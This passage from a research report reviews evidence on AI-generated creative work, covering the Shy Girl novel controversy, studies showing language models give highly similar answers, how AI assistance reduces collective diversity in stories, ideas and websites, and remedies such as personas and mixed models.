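Chen and colleagues suggest that people may treat their enjoyment as evidence of a human maker. People may also enjoy a picture more because they already believe a person made it. In the picture test, participants named their favourite only after judging all 50 pictures, so the order of the questions doesn't show which explanation is right. The poetry experiment asked for ratings first, and each extra point was associated with an 11.5-point rise in the chance of judging the poem human. But readers may have formed a view about the author before rating the poem. The picture test's participants were also readers of one blog, and probably more interested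 in AI than most people.

Whichever explanation is right, people will usually assume that a person made undisclosed AI work they like, so it competes on quality alone, without the penalty that an AI label would bring.

### *Shy Girl*

Mia Ballard self-published the horror novel *Shy Girl* in February 2025. It initially received positive reviews and thousands of ratings on the book site Goodreads, according to The Washington Times (2026). The publisher Hachette released it in Britain that November and planned an American edition for May 2026. By then, readers openly suspected that AI had written much of it. According to *StoryScope* (2026), a study of AI fiction, an analysis flagged about 78% of the text as AI-generated.

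In March 2026, a day after The New York Times presented its evidence, Hachette cancelled the American edition of *Shy Girl* and withdrew the British one. The A.V. Club's *Hachette yanks horror novel Shy Girl from shelves* reports that the company investigated and concluded that AI had generated large portions of the book. Ballard denies using AI and says an editor she hired used it, according to Newser's *Horror Novel Canceled After Allegations That It Was AI-Generated* (2026).

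The early praise for *Shy Girl* fits the results of the blind tests, since most of those readers presumably assumed that a person had written the book. If people tend to credit the works they love to human authors, the book's biggest fans were the least likely to suspect AI use. Ballard's explanation might not have saved the book's reputation even if every reader had accepted it, because people in the label experiments marked down AI-assisted stories as much as fully generated ones.

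This gives authors a reason not to disclose AI use, because those who say nothing are penalized only if someone finds out. None of the novels with AI text in Chakrabarty and colleagues' sales study carried a disclosure.

Detection tools may do little to change this. In the fiction test, a leading detector caught 97% of passages from models that had not been trained on an author's books, but only 3% from models that had. Publishers who rely on such tools will mostly catch authors who used ordinary prompts. *StoryScope* suggests that detection could improve, because its classifiers could distinguish AI stories from human ones by their narrative choices, even with surface style removed. A person who supplies the plot and uses AI only for the prose could presumably still avoid detection.

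*Shy Girl* is weaker evidence about what readers will buy. The Nightly's *Buzzy Horror novel Shy Girl cancelled for AI use* reports that the British edition had sold 1,800 print copies, but nobody knows how many it would have sold without the rumours. Hachette also had to protect its reputation with authors, and it withdrew the book before American readers could decide whether the rumours mattered to them.

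## Whether AI makes creative work more alike

Blind tests and review scores don't show whether AI makes creative work more alike, because they assess works one at a time. Someone who enjoys an AI story also cannot tell whether a hundred other people have received nearly the same one. Researchers have looked for sameness in what models write alone, in what people make with AI's help, and on a platform where artists have adopted AI. The evidence is strongest for cases where many people ask a model for the same thing, and weakest for culture as a whole.

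### Many answers to one request

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 25 language models 100 open-ended requests of the kind people make to chatbots, repeating each request 50 times per model. They measured how similar the answers' embeddings were, on a scale where identical texts score 1. In 79% of cases, the average similarity among one model's 50 answers to a request exceeded 0.8.

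Answers from different models were nearly as similar, with average similarity scores of 0.71 to 0.82. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our" when asked to describe a range of iPhone cases. Two versions of Alibaba's Qwen produced the same nine-word motto for a page about wealth and self-help.

Some of this similarity comes from answering the same request. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, reanalysed answers from 43 models that Jiang and colleagues had shared. They picked out pairs that answered one request with different ideas, such as a metaphor that called time a river and another that called it a thief. The typical pair still scored about 0.7 for similarity, and between 20% and 32% of the pairs scored above 0.8. Among all pairs of answers to the same request,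 Jiang and colleagues found 61% above 0.8, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. The models do repeat themselves, but the share of pairs above 0.8 is two to three times this baseline, a much smaller gap than the one between answers to the same request and answers to unrelated requests, which score about 0.1.

Jiang and colleagues' best-known example is a request for a metaphor about time, where the answers formed two visible clusters, one around rivers and a smaller one around weavers. Schaeffer and colleagues had a model label what each original answer compared time to, and found a river in 90% of them and weaving in only 3%, so the second cluster hardly existed. I don't find this reassuring, since two clusters would be more varied than one idea in 90% of answers. However, time was among the least varied of the 12 topics they tried. They also collected new answers from 15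 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and answers from the same model to the same request still had an average similarity of about 0.8.

People have compared time to a river since antiquity, but *Artificial Hivemind* does not measure how often they would do so today. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small online pilot to find out, but did not use the results because they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

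Nguyen, Tschiatschek and colleagues (2026) did include a human baseline in *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks*. They asked people and GPT-5.4 for creative hypotheses about odd events, such as stars vanishing from the sky one by one. Three annotators, who did not know where the answers came from, grouped those that expressed the same idea. On average, 20 human answers formed 7.5 groups, while 20 answers from the model formed 1.8. This check covered only two questions, but the gap is large.

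AI-generated stories can repeat plot elements. *Echoes in AI* (2025) collected 100 GPT-4 continuations of the opening of Franz Kafka's very short story *Give It Up*, and 16 of them used a bakery as a landmark. The paper calls such repeated elements echoes. They can recur in different words and in a different order, so counting repeated vocabulary misses many of them. A hundred people continuing the same opening would also repeat some details, such as asking a passer-by for directions, so the bakery count alone doesn't show how much less varied the model's stories are than people's.

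### Why models converge

Jiang and colleagues do not identify the cause, but they and others propose several, whose effects could add up. Companies train their models on overlapping collections of text, so the models learn similar patterns of which words usually follow which. Some of that text now comes from other models, which would make the models more alike.

Training on human preferences then narrows the range of a model's answers. Raters compare answers, and the developer adjusts the model to produce the kind they prefer. *Seeing the Hivemind* (Khan and Wester, 2026) cites research showing that raters tend to favour typical answers over unusual ones. Even a slight preference can have a large effect. If 55% of raters prefer the typical answer and 45% prefer a stranger one, a model wins the most comparisons by always giving the typical answer.

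The last step is sampling, in which the model picks each word at random according to its probability. A common setting, top-p 0.9, keeps the most likely options until their probabilities add up to at least 90% and discards the rest. The table applies the steps to whole metaphors, using invented numbers.

| | River | Thief | Weaver | 100 rarer images, in total | Chance that two answers match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
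| In the training text | 40% | 20% | 10% | 30% | 21% |
| After preference training | 70% | 15% | 7% | 8% | 52% |
| After top-p 0.9 | 76% | 16% | 8% | 0% | 61% |

In this example, preference training causes most of the loss of rare images, and sampling removes the rest. A different sampling method can only choose among the options that training has left reasonably probable. That may be why min-p, the method Jiang and colleagues tried, reduced extreme repetition but left most answers alike. A simpler explanation, from Schaeffer and colleagues, is that nobody has shown that min-p increases variety.

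### Stories and toys from AI ideas

People who use a model can reject or rewrite its output, so their work need not be as uniform as the model's. The best-known test is Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser's *Generative AI Enhances Individual Creativity but Reduces the Collective Diversity of Novel Content* (2024), in which about 300 people each wrote an eight-sentence story. One group had no help, a second could request one three-sentence idea from an OpenAI model, and a third could request up to five.

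Another 600 people rated the stories. Those by writers who could request up to five AI ideas scored 8.1% higher for novelty than stories written without AI, and 9% higher for usefulness, which included whether a story suited its audience. The least creative writers gained the most. But the stories in the AI groups were also more similar to one another than the unaided stories were, by 10.7% when writers could request one idea and by 8.9% when they could request five. Offering five ideas instead of one therefore restored little of the variety, perhaps because all five came from the same model.

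A rise of about a tenth is modest compared with the gap between people and models working alone, and it comes from a task in which everyone wrote to one of a few set topics. Still, each writer had a good reason to accept the idea, and the added similarity appeared only across the whole collection. The review *AI and Jobs* by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues reports the same trade-off across several fields.

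In a later study, *ChatGPT Decreases Idea Diversity in Brainstorming*, Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2025) reanalysed experiments in which people came up with ideas with or without ChatGPT. When the task was to invent a toy using a brick and a fan, only 6% of the ideas from the ChatGPT group were unique, compared with 100% of those from people without it. Nine people who used ChatGPT gave their toys the same name, "Build-a-Breeze Castle".

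An idea counts as unique in this sense if it overlaps with no other idea in its group, so the percentage can understate how varied a group's ideas are. A group with 100 ideas, six of them unique, would score 6% whether the other 94 formed 47 pairs, making 53 different ideas in total, or were all the same, making seven. The measure also depends on how many people take part. In a large enough group, two people without AI would think of the same toy, and the human figure would fall below 100%. The result is strong evidence that ChatGPT users' ideas overlapped far more often, but it does not mean that they had only 6% as many ideas.

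### Where a person takes part

AI can supply an idea, write the draft or revise it, and each may affect variety differently. Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* with a six-step writing process: a plan, a draft, and two rounds of review and revision. Each step went to a new person or a new copy of GPT-4 Turbo, which saw only the writing prompt and the previous step's output. After removing suspected AI use by participants, the researchers had 427 story versions, with contributions from 333 people. Other participants rated their creativity from 1 to 7.

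Stories made entirely by AI averaged 5.10 for creativity, compared with 4.35 for stories made entirely by people. In a second study, people handled one kind of step and AI did the rest. The table shows the average distance between stories written from the same prompt, so higher numbers mean more variety.

| Who did the work | Average distance between stories |
|---|---|
| AI at every step | 0.19 |
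| AI, with people reviewing | 0.21 |
| AI, with a person writing the draft | 0.28 |
| AI, with a person writing the plan | 0.36 |
| AI, with people revising | 0.40 |
| People at every step | 0.53 |

Having a human write the plan recovered roughly half of the variety lost to AI. Human review recovered almost none, because the AI could ignore the comments or work them into the same plot. Human drafts were about as varied as drafts that AI wrote from human plans, but two rounds of AI revision removed more of the variety from the human drafts. The variety from human revision survived because AI did not revise the text afterwards.

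Li and colleagues recommend giving people the planning step, because human revision lowered creativity to 4.54 while human planning kept it near the AI's level. Their averages fit that advice, but the drop after human revision was not statistically significant once they corrected for the number of comparisons. With about 24 stories in each condition, the study is too small to rank the steps reliably by creativity, though the differences in variety are much clearer.

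The study also suggests how AI revision makes stories more alike. The researchers had another model classify what each contributor did to a story's characters and events. In the all-AI chains, 44% of the operations were paraphrases, and the plots mostly stayed the same. People more often dropped an element or changed its role. In one all-human chain, a draft about a young man sleeping on a bench became a story about an AI's first moment of consciousness. The paraphrasing also shows a weakness in the measure, because new wording moves a story's embedding even if the plot stays the same.

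Other studies disagree about which part of the work people should do. *One Tool, One Taste?* (Boussioux, Zhao and Cho, 2026) summarises earlier research as finding that AI makes work more alike when it helps with ideas, but largely does not when people have the ideas and AI refines them. Nguyen and colleagues found almost the opposite. When AI supplied ideas and people wrote the answers, collective diversity was higher than among unaided people for the scientific hypotheses and only slightly lower for short stories. When people supplied the ideas and AI wrote the answers, diversity was lower on both tasks.

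One possible reason is that the ideas differed in size. The AI in Nguyen and colleagues' study offered several phrases of three to five words, and participants could ask for more. Doshi and Hauser's writers received three sentences, enough to fix a setting and most of a plot. In Li and colleagues' study, each person's plan had at least 60 words, which gave the AI a lot to follow. If so, how much of the final work the AI decides matters more than what the step is called.

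### How sameness grows as more people use AI

Doshi and Hauser compared groups in which everyone or nobody had access to AI ideas. Nguyen and colleagues calculated how similar works are when only some people use AI. The average then covers pairs of human works, pairs of AI works, and pairs with one of each. If a quarter of people copy an AI answer, only one pair in sixteen consists of two AI answers.

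The table applies their formula to the case where people copy an AI answer unchanged. It uses their finding that GPT-5.4's answers were about 33% as diverse as human ones, and assumes an AI answer differs from a human one as much as two human answers differ from each other.

| Share of people who copy AI | Collective diversity, compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| 0% | 100% |
| 25% | 96% |
| 50% | 83% |
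| 75% | 62% |
| 100% | 33% |

The first creators to use AI hardly reduce variety, and most of the loss comes after half of all creators are using it. Mild effects in a market where a minority uses AI are therefore a poor guide to what would happen if nearly everyone did.

People who choose AI may differ from those who refuse it, so Nguyen and colleagues let participants decide. Half accepted an offer to use the AI's answer unchanged, and diversity across the whole group fell to 84% of the level without AI, almost exactly as the calculation predicts. The group's answers were rated 24% higher in quality and took 40% less time, so people have strong reasons to use AI even though it makes the collection less diverse. Other research that Nguyen and colleagues cite found that the sameness continued after people lost access to AI, which suggests that repeated use can change how they work without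 it.

### Websites built by prompting

In most of these experiments, everyone gets the same task, but Boussioux and colleagues studied a case where every brief was different. Graduate students on a business course each chose a real business, such as a taco truck or a wedding photographer, and used AI to build its website. The course strongly recommended Lovable, a service that turns written instructions into a working site. The marking scheme rewarded original designs that avoided a generic AI look.

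The researchers turned screenshots of 73 homepages into embeddings and compared every pair. The average similarity was 23 out of 100, but each site's closest match typically scored 49. The most similar pair, two IT consultancies by different students, scored 86. Half the sites used Inter, a common typeface. One grouping method sorted 64 of the sites into six layouts, including a grid of cards under a large banner. Other settings produced between 3 and 12 layouts, so the six are only a rough description.

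Boussioux and colleagues calculate that the sites amounted to about 12 distinct designs and the businesses to about 22 distinct types. The two numbers are hard to compare because they come from different formulas, one applied to images and the other to categories. The study also didn't compare the sites with any built without AI. Other researchers found that websites had been growing more alike since 2007, partly because designers shared code libraries and had to make pages work on phones. Small businesses might have ended up with similar sites from any template service.

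The evidence about the students' perceptions is more useful. There was no detectable link between how unusual a student's site was and how much control they felt they had, how satisfied they were or how good they thought the site was. In nine recorded building sessions, only 3.4% of the spoken judgements concerned originality. Mikeda (2026), in *Individual Gain, Collective Loss*, offers a theory of why people don't notice the sameness. In this theory, regular users get practice at steering the AI and polishing its output, but the software never shows them what others got from similar instructions. Mikeda presents no new data, but the theory fits the behaviour of these students, who knew they would earn marks for originality.

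### Platforms over time

Eric Zhou and Dokyun Lee (2024), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Human Creativity, and Art*, studied more than 4 million works by over 50,000 users of an art-sharing platform. Artists who adopted image generators produced about 25% more work over time, and people who viewed their work were about 50% more likely to mark it as a favourite.

Among artists who adopted AI, the most novel works became more novel in subject matter, while the average work became less so. In visual style, both became less novel. AI seems to have helped some artists find new subjects while making their pictures look more conventional. The same pattern is plausible for stock images. New pictures there differed slightly more from the old ones, but the measure used probably misses much of the visual finish that the new pictures share.

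Average originality can fall even as the number of original works rises. Suppose artists used to post 100 pictures a month, 20 of them original, and now post 160, 24 of them original. The original share has fallen from 20% to 15%, but there are four more original pictures. Boussioux and colleagues describe a later study of the same platform, which found that AI users' pieces were less novel on average but added more novelty in total because there were more of them.

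The other markets in this report give little evidence either way. The illustrators on Pixiv most exposed to AI spread their work across more franchises, which could make the site more or less varied. No study has measured how similar games on Steam are to each other.

Laboratory results probably overstate the effect on culture as a whole, because people outside the laboratory don't all make the same request. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, answers to unrelated requests have a similarity of about 0.1, even if the same model wrote them. Suppose answers to the same request score 0.8 when AI writes them and 0.6 when people do. If only one pair of people in ten makes the same request, the average similarity across all pairs is about 0.17 with AI and 0.15 without it. The repetition would be noticeable mainly to readers who want only one kind of story, such as vampire romances.

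Vampire romances by people also seem to resemble one another, judging by the stock phrases in the human-written bestsellers that Chakrabarty and colleagues studied. Comparing AI fiction with literary novels or the most original human work would therefore exaggerate how much more alike AI makes fiction. The relevant baseline is what readers of that genre would otherwise have bought.

### Ways to restore variety

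The easiest remedy for sameness is to change the prompt. Schaeffer and colleagues tested five rewordings of a request for a metaphor, across 12 topics and 15 models. The strongest told the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery, and the answers varied along about three times as many dimensions of the embedding as answers to the plain request. Among the answers that the researchers could classify, the share expressing the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% under the strongest rewordings.

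But the effective number of different ideas, which gives less weight to rare ones, rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, a change that was not statistically significant. The new prompts seem to have made the wording more varied and the most common idea less dominant, without adding many ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues did not test whether the metaphors were still good.

A prompt can also make work more uniform in one respect and more varied in another. In *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?*, Inoshita, Omura and colleagues (2026) had an OpenAI model rewrite 1,375 student essays under three instructions, and used another model to score their structure. Variation in the essays' cohesion fell by 70% to 78%, while the range of perspectives grew. Specific instructions about argument structure made the essays vary more in depth of argument. Students took no part in the rewriting, so the study doesn't show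 how they would use AI. More uniform cohesion may be an improvement if it means fewer essays are hard to follow.

Giving different people different versions of the AI worked better. Nguyen and colleagues compared a single model with a mixture of five models, each answering as a randomly assigned persona, such as a crime fiction enthusiast in Washington. The table shows how much diversity each change added if everyone used AI, in percentage points of the human-only level.

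| How people used AI | Hypotheses: personas | Hypotheses: more models | Stories: personas | Stories: more models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied its answer | +24 | +20 | +31 | +15 |
| Edited its draft | +8 | −3 | +9 | +5 |
| Wrote from its ideas | 0 | −2 | +1 | +7 |

The remedies helped most where AI did all the work and the most variety had been lost. In the smaller test with human annotators, 20 answers from a mixture of ten models with personas formed 7.2 groups of ideas, close to the 7.5 for people. Jiang and colleagues warned that combining models might not help much because the models are so alike. The table partly supports this, since personas added more variety than extra models did when people copied the AI's answer. A single user can't produce this gain by choosing a persona, because it depends on other users having different ones. A company that runs a chatbot could assign personas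 at random, though some users would be annoyed by answers that reflect interests they don't share.

Khan and Wester built a tool that makes a model's output less typical of that model. It asks the model the same question 12 times, finds the centre of the answers and the phrases they share, then makes those phrases and other predictable words less likely. A slider sets the strength of the effect. Compared with ordinary output, the text was 85% to 167% more divergent and had 43% to 95% fewer stock phrases. In a study with 16 people, 11 said they would use the strongest setting for several kinds of task, compared with 3 for the ordinary model.

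The tool measures how far an idea is from the model's usual answer, not how much users' ideas differ from one another. If it steers everyone who asks for a science fiction plot away from an AI uprising, they could all end up with the same plot about a sentient ocean. A better test would give the tool to a large group and, as Doshi and Hauser did, compare the finished stories with one another.
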